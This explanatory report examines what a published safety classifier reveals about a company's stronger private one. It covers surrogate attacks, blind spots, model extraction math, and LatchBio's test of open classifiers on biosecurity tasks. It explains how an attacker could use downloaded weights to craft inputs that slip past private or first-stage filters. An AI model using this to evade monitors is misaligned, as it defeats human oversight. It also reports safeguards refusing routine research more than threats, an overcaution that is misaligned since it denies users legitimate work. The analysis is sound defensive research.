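# Publishing safety classifiers while keeping stronger versions private: what a released copy reveals

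## What is a safety classifier, and what could a published copy give away?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text, images or conversations for violations of a content or misuse policy. AI companies run them on what people type into chatbots and image generators and on what those systems produce. Online platforms run them on uploads. Some companies publish a classifier for others to use and keep a stronger one for their own products. If the two share a policy or training data, anyone who studies the published model may learn something about the private one.

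### Scores and thresholds

A classifier takes in the content and, in newer designs, a statement of the rule to apply. The French AI company Mistral sets out one such design in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). The model receives an instruction that fixes the context and the strictness, a yes/no question (does this content promote physical violence?), and the content itself. It computes a logit, meaning a raw number with no upper or lower limit, for "yes" and another for "no". Call them a and b. The score is then

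s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the gap a − b. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88.

Older classifiers don't take the policy as input. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, developers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them according to a written policy, and train the classifier on the labels. The policy text is not part of the training data. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, therefore contain an approximation of the policy based on whatever distinguishes the unsafe examples from the safe ones.

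To turn a score into a verdict, the operator picks a threshold t and acts on everything that scores above it. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes. In the formula above, this is where a − b equals ln(t / (1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.5 puts the boundary at a gap of 0 and a threshold of 0.9 puts it at about 2.2. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more harmful content. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for these models, notes that too many false positives block users from safe content, while too many false negatives let unsafe content reach them.

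Setting a classifier to catch more harmful prompts also makes it flag more harmless ones. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested an open classifier, Aegis-Guard-D, on prompts from finance, medicine and law. The classifier caught 43.5% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones, and 75.4% when it was set to flag 5%. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier does as well as it did on the test.

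| Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44 | 56 | 999 | 4% |
| 5% | 75 | 25 | 4,995 | 1.5% |

Some 30 extra catches cost about 4,000 extra false alarms. The last column, which engineers call precision, looks dismal because harm is rare in this traffic. On a test set that was half harmful, the 1% setting would score about 98%. This is one reason to take seriously the warning in ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that precision on an evaluation set can look very different on real traffic. (ROOST is a nonprofit that builds open safety tools.)

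Companies with large services therefore keep false-alarm rates very low. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The researchers set thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

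Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better model can reduce both. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared three classifiers as filters on medical questions. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models, each blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of the harmful questions and almost none of the harmless ones. The paper suggests that the service's training data did not cover well-disguised medical harm. A high threshold could also explain part of the result, and someone who sees only the verdicts cannot easily tell the two causes apart.

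### The classifier in a deployed system

A company usually checks both what goes into a model and what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that checks all text and images sent to the image generator and stops the job if any of them violates policy. The monitor then checks the finished image before the user sees it.

Running a strong classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so some companies screen the traffic first with a classifier that needs less. In one version of the Anthropic system, the first stage passed about 10% of traffic to a larger second stage. Cunningham and colleagues point out that many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, since it only escalates and never refuses. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and a slower reasoning model reviews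 it.

ROOST says that after a classifier flags content, responsible use also requires trained reviewers, a decision about what happens next, a record of that decision and, for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a report to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The company may then act against the account. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a ChatGPT user who tries to find CSAM gets a warning, loses the conversation and cannot use the service for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

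These layers are a large part of why a downloadable copy is valuable to an attacker. Someone who experiments on the live service risks losing the account with each failure, and learns only that some part of the system refused. Experiments on a downloaded model don't carry that risk, and the company never sees them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that if an attacker can get a weak first model to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the stronger model behind it. A published classifier that resembles only the first stage could therefore still be useful to an attacker.

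### Terms for copying and attack

The teacher is a private classifier whose outputs a developer uses to train another model, called the student. For example, the teacher might be a large model that has scored ten million messages from a company's own service, and the student might be a version small enough for a modest platform to run, which the company then publishes. Training the student on the teacher's outputs is called distillation. If the teacher scored a message 0.83, the training procedure penalises the student for giving it any other score.

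White-box access means having a model's weights. Someone who downloads the student can compute exactly how each change to an input would affect its score. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reserves the term for attackers who also know the training data, and would call the downloader a "gray-box" attacker. The looser sense suits a published classifier better. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs, like an ordinary chatbot customer who types a message and gets an answer or a refusal.

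A surrogate is a model that an attacker can study freely in place of the real target. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, such as a photograph with pixel changes too slight for a person to notice. NIST describes an attack that uses both, in which the attacker develops adversarial examples on the surrogate and then tries them on the target.

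### Why publish one version and keep another

Many platforms cannot train their own classifier. ROOST reports that tools for detecting new abuse images have often cost more than these platforms can pay. It adds that a few companies file most of the reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of other registered providers file too few or none. In *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute makes the same point about small businesses and open classifiers.

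Publishing a classifier also lets outsiders test it. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes how LatchBio, a biology software company, ran its own biosecurity benchmark on Mistral's classifier within days of its release. In its earlier work on closed services, LatchBio could not separate a classifier's performance from that of the rest of the system.

Companies' practices may also become more alike. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues argue in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that published performance figures help organisations set thresholds and plan human review, and over time help the field agree on common metrics. Their example is an image classifier that vetted organisations use remotely through OpenAI's API, so a company can provide some of these benefits without releasing a model's weights.

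One reason to keep a stronger version private is that "making these models open-source can help attackers as well as defenders," as the AI safety professor David Krueger told Nolan. Another is that release is permanent. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praises one open classifier as a resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That protects the platforms that depend on it, but a company that discovers a flaw can fix only its private model, not the copies that attackers hold.

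Some of the gap between the two versions is due to computing limits rather than secrecy, since a company that wants people to use its published classifier has good reason to make it smaller. OpenAI says that in some recent launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of its total compute, which few small platforms could match. Mistral built its classifier to run on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor.

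### The attacker and the target

The attacker here has the student's weights and wants to defeat the private teacher or learn about it. They have unlimited access to the student, but at best black-box access to the teacher through a product, where other safeguards obscure its verdicts and the company can close their account.

Fooling the student does not in itself help this attacker. But any platform that uses the student as its own filter faces an attacker with white-box access to its defences. This is a separate danger that would exist even if the company had no private classifier.

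A fair measure of the leak also needs a baseline. NIST notes that, according to several papers, different models learn intersecting decision boundaries, which is one reason adversarial examples carry over from one model to another. An attacker can therefore learn a little about almost any private classifier from an independent model, meaning a classifier for the same task whose developers never used the teacher's outputs. Independent models are already free to download, so the leak from releasing a student is only what an attacker can learn from it beyond what those models reveal.

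### Four kinds of leak

An attacker who knows the teacher's boundary can predict how it will classify an input and estimate how large a change would flip the result. The student's weights may reveal only part of this boundary, because the private system's threshold is set outside the model and the company can change it without retraining. If the student reproduces the teacher's scores, an attacker can use it to rank inputs from mild to severe, but still has to find the score at which the company starts to refuse.

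Blind spots are harmful inputs that the teacher fails to flag. They can lie far from the boundary, since a classifier can be confidently wrong. A student can inherit them, because distillation trains it to repeat the teacher's mistakes, and it will probably add others because it is smaller. The attacker finds both kinds mixed together. Some evidence suggests that classifiers with the same training data make different mistakes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a weak and a strong classifier in sequence sometimes did slightly better than the strong one alone, which they attributed to uncorrelated errors. But the gain came from removing false alarms, so it is only weak evidence about whether the two models miss the same harmful inputs.

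Documentation can expose a classifier's blind spot even without the weights. Rodriguez and colleagues discuss OpenAI's published figures for its image classifier, which detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Platforms need these figures to compensate for the gap, but publishing them also makes them available to people who could exploit it.

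A classifier's written policy is a separate secret from its learned boundary, which approximates that policy. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes training on synthetic data that a model generates from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules. One rule allows help with college chemistry homework and forbids help with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemicals. Someone who asked enough questions on either side of such a line could work out roughly where it falls and which subjects the rules leave out. Classifiers that take the policy as part of their input reduce this risk, because a company can publish the model and keep its own policy text on its servers.

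Of the possible leaks, only a leak of training data may harm people other than the publisher. *RSafe* (2025) describes OpenAI's moderation classifier as trained on more than 150,000 labelled samples, some of them from real use. The image classifier was trained on access-controlled material from past abuse cases. The typical attack is membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a given record was in a model's training data. NIST classifies attacks on a model's data separately from attacks on the model itself, such as extraction, in which the attacker builds a copy from the model's answers to queries.

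A release can be safe in one of these respects and unsafe in another. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. A published student of such a model could not expose users' messages, but its verdicts might follow the company's written rules closely enough to reveal them. A student of a classifier trained on real abuse reports might differ so much from its teacher that adversarial examples made on one rarely worked on the other. Someone could still use the student to confirm that a particular report was in the training set.

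## What have AI companies published, and what have they kept back?

Some companies let anyone download the weights of their safety classifiers. Others keep the weights on their own servers and answer queries through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send inputs and receive scores. Still others release nothing. Some downloadable classifiers have a fixed policy trained into the weights, while others take a user-written policy as input.

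| Form of release | Examples | What outsiders get | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, fixed policy | Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma | The model and its categories | Any stronger internal model |
| Weights, user's policy | OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Mistral's Shieldstral | The model, without the company's policy | Internal policies and any stronger model |
| API for anyone | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | A score for each query, category definitions | Weights, training data |
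| API for vetted organisations | OpenAI's abuse-image classifier | Scores, for approved organisations only | Weights, training images |
| No release | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | Refusals in the product, published descriptions | Weights, scores, thresholds |

### Fixed policies and user-written policies

Llama Guard 4 has a fixed policy, a numbered list of categories, and names the category that a flagged input violates. LatchBio mentions two of them, S9 (indiscriminate weapons) and S14 (code interpreter abuse). Someone who used the weights to map these categories would gain an advantage against a private Meta classifier only to the extent that the private classifier enforces similar rules. In *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on its own classifier, Mistral objects to fixed categories because they give the same content the same label on every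 platform, whether the platform serves security researchers or people in distress.

In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes the policy as a plain-language question. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a smaller model of the same type, which scores several categories in one pass and is fast enough for live chat. A company that publishes such a model can keep its own policy private, but it gives away the model's general ability to apply policies, along with whatever mistakes the model makes.

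Mistral's account of its training data shows how a developer teaches that skill. An LLM takes a harmless text and rewrites it to break one rule but not a closely related one. The rewritten text then appears twice in training, once with a question about the first rule (answer: yes) and once with a question about the second (answer: no). Since the text is identical in both cases, the model can only get both answers right by attending to the question. Mistral tested the result on a separately designed set of categories and reports an F1 score of 91.3%. (F1 combines precision P and recall R, the share of harmful items caught, as 2PR / (P + R), so a model needs both to score well.)

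About 45 million of Shieldstral's 54 million training samples came from open-source text datasets, so most of what an attacker could learn about its data is already public. Mistral also used an open-source LLM to check the labels in these datasets and dropped every sample whose label didn't match the LLM's. Like distillation, this filtering can transfer some of the LLM's classification patterns to Shieldstral, but anyone can download that LLM too. Mistral doesn't name any private classifier as a teacher in its description of the data.

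### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is the closest public example of a company releasing one classifier and keeping a stronger related one private. It comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. OpenAI made both by further training gpt-oss, its open general-purpose models, for classification. The user supplies a policy and some content, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

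OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard but has kept a related model, Safety Reasoner, private. Safety Reasoner is the slower model in OpenAI's two-stage checks for biology and self-harm, and it also checks images and videos during generation. OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard "an open-weight implementation of an approach we developed internally", but doesn't describe the open models as distilled from Safety Reasoner. ROOST, which worked on the release, went further, describing gpt-oss-safeguard as a moderation model "currently used" in important products. But OpenAI's figures list Safety Reasoner separately, with different scores, which is evidence against taking that description literally.

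OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the open models. The announcement describes reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model when its verdict matches the judgement of human experts, but the passage appears to be about Safety Reasoner. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) adds that OpenAI trained the open models to reason from a supplied policy and used no additional biological or cybersecurity data. Neither document mentions distillation or describes the labelled examples.

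OpenAI's phrase allows at least two possibilities. If Safety Reasoner labelled the examples, the open models are its students. If human experts did, the open models count as independent, though they may still resemble Safety Reasoner more than a competitor's classifier would, since the same experts could have trained both. OpenAI has neither disclosed a teacher-student link nor ruled one out.

Besides Safety Reasoner's weights, OpenAI kept back its internal policies, the detailed taxonomy that Safety Reasoner uses to decide how a product should respond, and the small classifiers that run before it. OpenAI often starts a new product with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. Safety Reasoner can apply a revised policy sooner than the company could retrain a classifier, so the policies an attacker worked out at launch might be out of date a few months later.

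### How close are the open models to the private one?

OpenAI compared Safety Reasoner and the open models on an internal test and two public datasets. The comparison also included GPT-5 (a general-purpose model) and the original gpt-oss models.

| Model | Weights | Internal test (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | private | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
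| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | open | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | open | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | private | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | open | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The internal scores look low because the test is strict. Each model received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the input correctly under all of them. Suppose there were five policies and errors were independent. A model right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47%, and one right 88% of the time about 53%. The six-point gap between the larger open model and Safety Reasoner could therefore come from a difference of about two points per policy.

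Further training raised the 120b model from 32.5% to 46.3%, closing about 70% of the gap between the original gpt-oss-120b and Safety Reasoner. Because gpt-oss is also public, an outsider can compare the weights before and after this training and see exactly how they changed.

On the 2022 dataset, which OpenAI published with an earlier paper, the private model, Safety Reasoner, has no lead. On ToxicChat, a set of real queries to an open-source chatbot, it leads by about two points. OpenAI doesn't explain why the gap is wider on the internal test. Safety Reasoner may have been trained more on OpenAI's own policies, or the public datasets may be too easy or too noisy to distinguish between good models. The first explanation would be more reassuring to a company deciding what to release, because it would mean that the private model's advantage comes from material the company never released.

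An attacker would want to know how often two classifiers agree, but accuracy doesn't show this. Safety Reasoner got 52.2% of the internal test fully right and the larger open model got 46.3%. The two models could have succeeded on nearly the same inputs or, since the percentages add up to less than 100%, in principle on entirely different ones. OpenAI reports no fidelity figure for the pair, and outsiders can't calculate one without Safety Reasoner's verdicts.

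Most of the adversarial tests in the technical report treat gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot and measure whether it gives unsafe answers, not how easily an altered input changes its verdict. OpenAI advises against using the open models as chatbots, but ran these tests because people might do so. One test comes closer, checking whether the model follows the operator's instructions when a user's message tries to override them. The 20b model followed them 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the original gpt-oss-20b. This matters to a platform that uses the smaller model as a filter, since the content under review often comes from the people the platform is trying to stop.

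The model also shows its written reasoning, which a bare score would not expose. Developers and attackers can both read it to see why the model reached a verdict. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that don't reflect the policy the model received.

OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. A company with that much private data might well train a dedicated classifier on it. The company would then reveal less about its strongest defence by publishing a policy-reading model built without that data than by publishing a smaller copy of the dedicated classifier.

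### Access through an API

Developers can use OpenAI's moderation endpoint to check text and images for free. It returns a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. The documentation defines every category and gives examples for some. Unlike a downloaded model, the model behind the endpoint can change at any time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading it and warns developers that they may have to recalibrate any rules based on the scores.

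The Moderation API endpoint may reveal something about OpenAI's private defences. For biology and self-harm, the company says it runs "models like those used in the Moderation API" as the first stage, before Safety Reasoner. This doesn't establish that the public and internal models are the same, but if they are close, anyone who can query the endpoint has black-box access to something similar to the first stage, with scores as well as verdicts.

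Access to OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images, launched in November 2026, is much narrower. Organisations have to apply, and according to ROOST, OpenAI approves only those that can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Approved organisations pay nothing and can use ROOST's free software, Coop, to review and report images. The classifier gives a score for how likely an image is to show abuse and a separate signal for whether AI may have generated it.

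OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, Newsroom America reports. Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because getting the same number of correct flags from 52% as many total flags raises precision by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. The main benefit is less work for reviewers. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) notes that the images came from ChatGPT and that other services may see different results.

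Early partners reported results that are hard to compare. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. The fal figure measures precision and the SafetyKit figure measures recall, while the share of bans also depends on invideo AI's own enforcement rules.

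The detection rates in the model card vary by race and are lowest for images tagged as showing Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap in practice depends on how closely the test set resembles real material, and that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. They point out that no other developer publishes such a card, so nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better. One co-author, Camille François, works at ROOST, which was OpenAI's launch partner. ROOST says that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

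OpenAI's (2026) card also has a section titled "Additional internal signals for severe subcategories". The title shows that OpenAI treats some signals about the worst material as internal, but not what those signals measure or whether they come from the same model as the score that approved organisations receive.

An API limited to vetted organisations exposes much less to attackers than a download does. They would have to get approved or take over an approved organisation's account, and OpenAI could then cut off their access. To map the classifier's boundary, they would also need a supply of abuse images, which are illegal to possess in most countries. That law strongly deters honest researchers who want to check OpenAI's figures but does little to deter people who already have such images.

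### No release

Anthropic has not released its Constitutional Classifiers in any of these forms. Its papers describe the design, the stages and the overall refusal rates. Users can see the system at work when Claude refuses a request, but a refusal reveals little about the classifiers because another safeguard may have caused it. LatchBio mentions that some providers have discussed probes that read the main model's activations.

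The secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the classifier works. They can measure how often the whole product refuses, but they can't tell whether a missed threat got past a weak classifier or was never sent to a stronger one.

### How useful are the open classifiers?

The case for publishing a classifier is weaker if the published version doesn't work well. In August 2026, LatchBio tested six open classifiers on biology, where the leading companies' own safeguards have to be strong. It used 33 red-team tasks, which contained a hidden or dual-use threat, and 40 routine research tasks from its existing benchmark. It put each task's data file into the prompt, ran every classifier three times and took the majority verdict. It gave Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard a written biosecurity policy, while the other four used their built-in categories.

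| Classifier | Threats flagged | Legitimate tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest useful threshold | 24% | more than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

A useful filter flags a much larger share of threats than of legitimate tasks. Of the four in the table, only Llama Guard 4 did this, but it also blocked more than half of the legitimate tasks. LatchBio gives Llama Guard 4's overall accuracy as 58%, the highest of the six. A filter that flagged nothing would have scored 55%, because it would have got all 40 legitimate tasks right. With 37 of 73 correct (51%), gpt-oss-safeguard did slightly worse than having no filter.

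No threshold would make Shieldstral reliably separate threats from legitimate tasks, because it tended to give threats the lower scores. The average was 0.005 for threats and 0.072 for legitimate tasks. LatchBio reports an AUC of 0.41, which is the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate task. Random scoring would give 0.5.

The classifiers often flagged tasks for reasons unrelated to the danger. Five of the six flagged a malaria-control project and a study of how a meningitis virus binds. LatchBio suspects that disease names triggered the flags because they appeared mostly alongside outbreaks and infections in the models' training data. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to real threats, counting repeated runs. It flagged most threats as code interpreter abuse instead, perhaps because those requests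 contained scripts or data files. Its 76% detection rate for threats therefore overstates how well it recognises biological weapons.

LatchBio could read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning. It usually mentioned the policy and often discussed dual use, yet it concluded that the request was harmless in 84% of runs on red-team tasks. In one case, the model accepted a request's stated purpose without the analysis that would have exposed the threat. On threats, the reasoning had a median length of 343 words in successful runs and 141 in failed ones, but on legitimate tasks the longer runs were more often wrong.

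With only 33 threats, these results have wide margins of error. gpt-oss-safeguard's detection rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 41%. The post also gives Nemotron an overall accuracy of roughly 28%, although the rates in the table would produce about 52%. The setup was also difficult, since the classifiers had to read long stretches of raw genetic sequence without tools. This made WildGuard produce repetitive nonsense. LatchBio acknowledges that some of the classifiers had not been trained on tasks like these, and it tried only one wording of the policy.

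OpenAI added no biological data when it trained gpt-oss-safeguard, which may partly explain the model's test result. Leaving that data out allowed the company to rely on its earlier assessment of the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss. It probably also made the model safer to publish and less able to recognise a biological threat, which limits what the test reveals about OpenAI's private two-stage system for biology.

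In LatchBio's earlier study, the closed APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also tended to refuse routine research more often than red-team requests. The private safeguards may react to the same superficial cues as the open classifiers. If so, an attacker could learn about this weakness from almost any independent model. But the benchmark could also produce the pattern, because some of its red-team tasks deliberately hide the threat and some of its routine tasks name a dangerous disease.

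## How much of a private classifier can be rebuilt from a published copy?

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates a copy's accuracy, meaning how often it is right, from its fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same verdict as the original, right or wrong. The two goals conflict whenever the original makes mistakes. A platform that downloads a safety classifier wants accuracy, but an attacker looking for inputs that the private classifier misses wants fidelity, because a more accurate copy would flag those inputs.

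### Fidelity on the teacher's errors

Suppose a private classifier is wrong on 5% of a test set. A flawless classifier built without querying it would agree with it on the other 95%, giving 95% fidelity, but would repeat none of its errors. A copy with only 93% fidelity could repeat all of them. The attacker therefore cares most about the share of the private classifier's errors that the copy also makes. Only the company can easily calculate this share, because it requires both the private classifier's verdicts and the correct answers.

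How closely a copy appears to match the original also depends on the test inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning, warns that a copy can match the original on ordinary data and still differ on inputs unlike that data, so it recommends also testing on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. For a text classifier, most such inputs would be gibberish, so adding more borderline and harmful messages to the test set would probably be more useful.

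Even when a copy has high fidelity, an attacker who knows only that overall figure can't rely on the copy's verdict for a particular input. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied a classifier that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They then made thousands of variants of the copy by randomly switching off a few of its units. Some variants that still agreed closely with the original differed from the copy on 8% to 10% of people. Depending on the attack and the settings, between 20% and 74% of people got a different prediction from at least one variant. All the variants came from a single stolen copy, so the figures don't measure how much two separately trained students would differ.

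### Solving for a simple classifier

For the simplest classifiers, an attacker can skip the approximation and calculate the weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for logistic classifiers, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight, add an offset and squeeze the total into a score between 0 and 1. With two features x₁ and x₂,

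s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

The log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), undo the squeezing and equal w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Each score therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights. Take a classifier that returns these three scores:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | b = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 + 2 = 3 |
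| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ = −1 + 2 = 1 |

After three queries the attacker can compute the score of any input. At a threshold of 0.5, the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 2. Copying a classifier with d features takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for the two-class models they tried, and their copies reproduced the scores almost exactly. At the prices Google then charged, each copy would have cost less than ten cents.

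A bare verdict contains much less information than a score, because it only shows which side of the boundary the input is on. In the example, the classifier labels (0, 0) harmless and (1, 0) harmful, so the boundary crosses somewhere between them. The attacker can test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the crossing and repeat. Ten queries locate the crossing, at x₁ = 2/3, to within a thousandth. About a dozen more find where the boundary meets the other axis, at x₂ = 2, and the two points determine the line. The scores remain unknown, since weights of 6 and 2 with an offset of −4 would produce the same verdicts. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, using verdicts alone took about 50 times as many queries as using scores for two-class linear models, and up to 100 times as many for some other models.

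Verdicts have one advantage for an attacker, though: they trace the boundary at the company's actual threshold.

### Why deep networks resist exact recovery

A neural network has no single equation of this kind. It passes the input through layers of units, and in a common design called ReLU, each unit outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. The network's output is therefore made up of flat pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with one hidden layer by locating the bends and comparing the slopes on either side, which gave them each unit's weights. For a network with 100,000 parameters, this took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.98% of test images. The attack needed raw outputs at 64-bit precision and failed when the outputs were rounded or only labels were returned.

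Additional layers make the problem much harder. Bends from every layer appear together, so the attacker has to work out which layer each one comes from. The attacker can control a deep unit's inputs only through the units before it. Small numerical errors in the first layer also grow in each later one.

Cryptographers have since overcome some of these obstacles, at least for small networks. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), Ito, Miura and Todo used labels alone to rebuild trained networks with four or six hidden layers. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) removes a computational bottleneck in such attacks, making them several orders of magnitude faster, and applies its method to LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

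These attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the network's layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, dropped that assumption for attackers who can see raw outputs. In their method, the attacker guesses a layer's width and looks for patterns that appear only when the guess is right, so a company can't count on a secret architecture to protect its model.

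Depth and size offer better protection. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that the switches an attacker has to observe become exponentially harder to find as layers are added, although it also proposes a partial workaround. Ito and colleagues recovered networks with 16 units per layer and roughly 14,000 parameters in total, whereas Mistral's Shieldstral has 3 billion. Their attack also requires sending arbitrary real-valued inputs, but a text classifier accepts only discrete words. An attacker therefore seems unlikely to recover a large private safety classifier exactly by querying its product. Publishing a student doesn't make this much easier, because its weights normally differ from the private classifier's.

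### Copies made by training

An attacker who can't solve for the weights can instead train a model on the target's answers. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, which its owner had trained on a billion private Instagram images. They sent it the images in ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million, and trained a copy on the scores it returned. As a baseline, they trained an independent model with the same architecture on ImageNet's public labels.

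| Share of ImageNet used | Fidelity of independent model | Fidelity of copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| 100% | 95.1% | 96.2% |

The public labels alone accounted for nearly all of the agreement. With the full set, using the target's answers removed about a quarter of the remaining disagreement. This is a loose measure, based on each model's five likeliest classes out of 1,000, and it doesn't isolate the target's errors, where the copy's advantage could be larger.

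Randomness in training also limits fidelity. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly trained copies of a classifier for pictures of clothing on its exact training set. The copies agreed with it on about 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67% of images altered to fool it and 60% of random inputs. Matching the random choices made in training raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%. The low agreement on altered images matters more to an attacker, who works near the decision boundary and rarely uses typical inputs.

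### The owner as extractor

A company that distills a student from its private classifier does what this attacker does, but with far better access. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that authorised distillation can use the teacher's internal probabilities and hidden states (the numbers passed between its layers). Outsiders usually see only outputs. The company also has messages from its own service and can score as many as it likes without risking a ban.

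A copy matches the original classifier more closely when it is trained on more of the original's answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues reached 54% fidelity with 250 answers and 87% with 4,000. When they also gave the copy unlabelled pictures of the same kind, 250 answers were enough for 89%. A company that trains a student on ten million scored messages has plenty of both answers and unlabelled examples. Jagielski and colleagues list a public distilled version of the target among the things an attacker may already have.

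The owner, however, wants a small classifier that works, rather than maximum fidelity to the teacher. It may add human labels that correct the teacher's mistakes, and it has no reason to preserve the teacher's blind spots. How closely the student follows the teacher also depends on the training loss, including whether the student learns from the teacher's scores or only its verdicts.

### An upper limit on the leak

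Information theory sets a ceiling on what the student can reveal. The data processing inequality states that no processing of data can add information about where the data came from. Let T be the teacher, L the set of messages with the teacher's labels, and S the student. If the teacher affects the student only through L, then

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; L)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Anyone who had the labelled messages could train the student themselves. Publishing the student therefore can't reveal more about the teacher than publishing the whole labelled set would.

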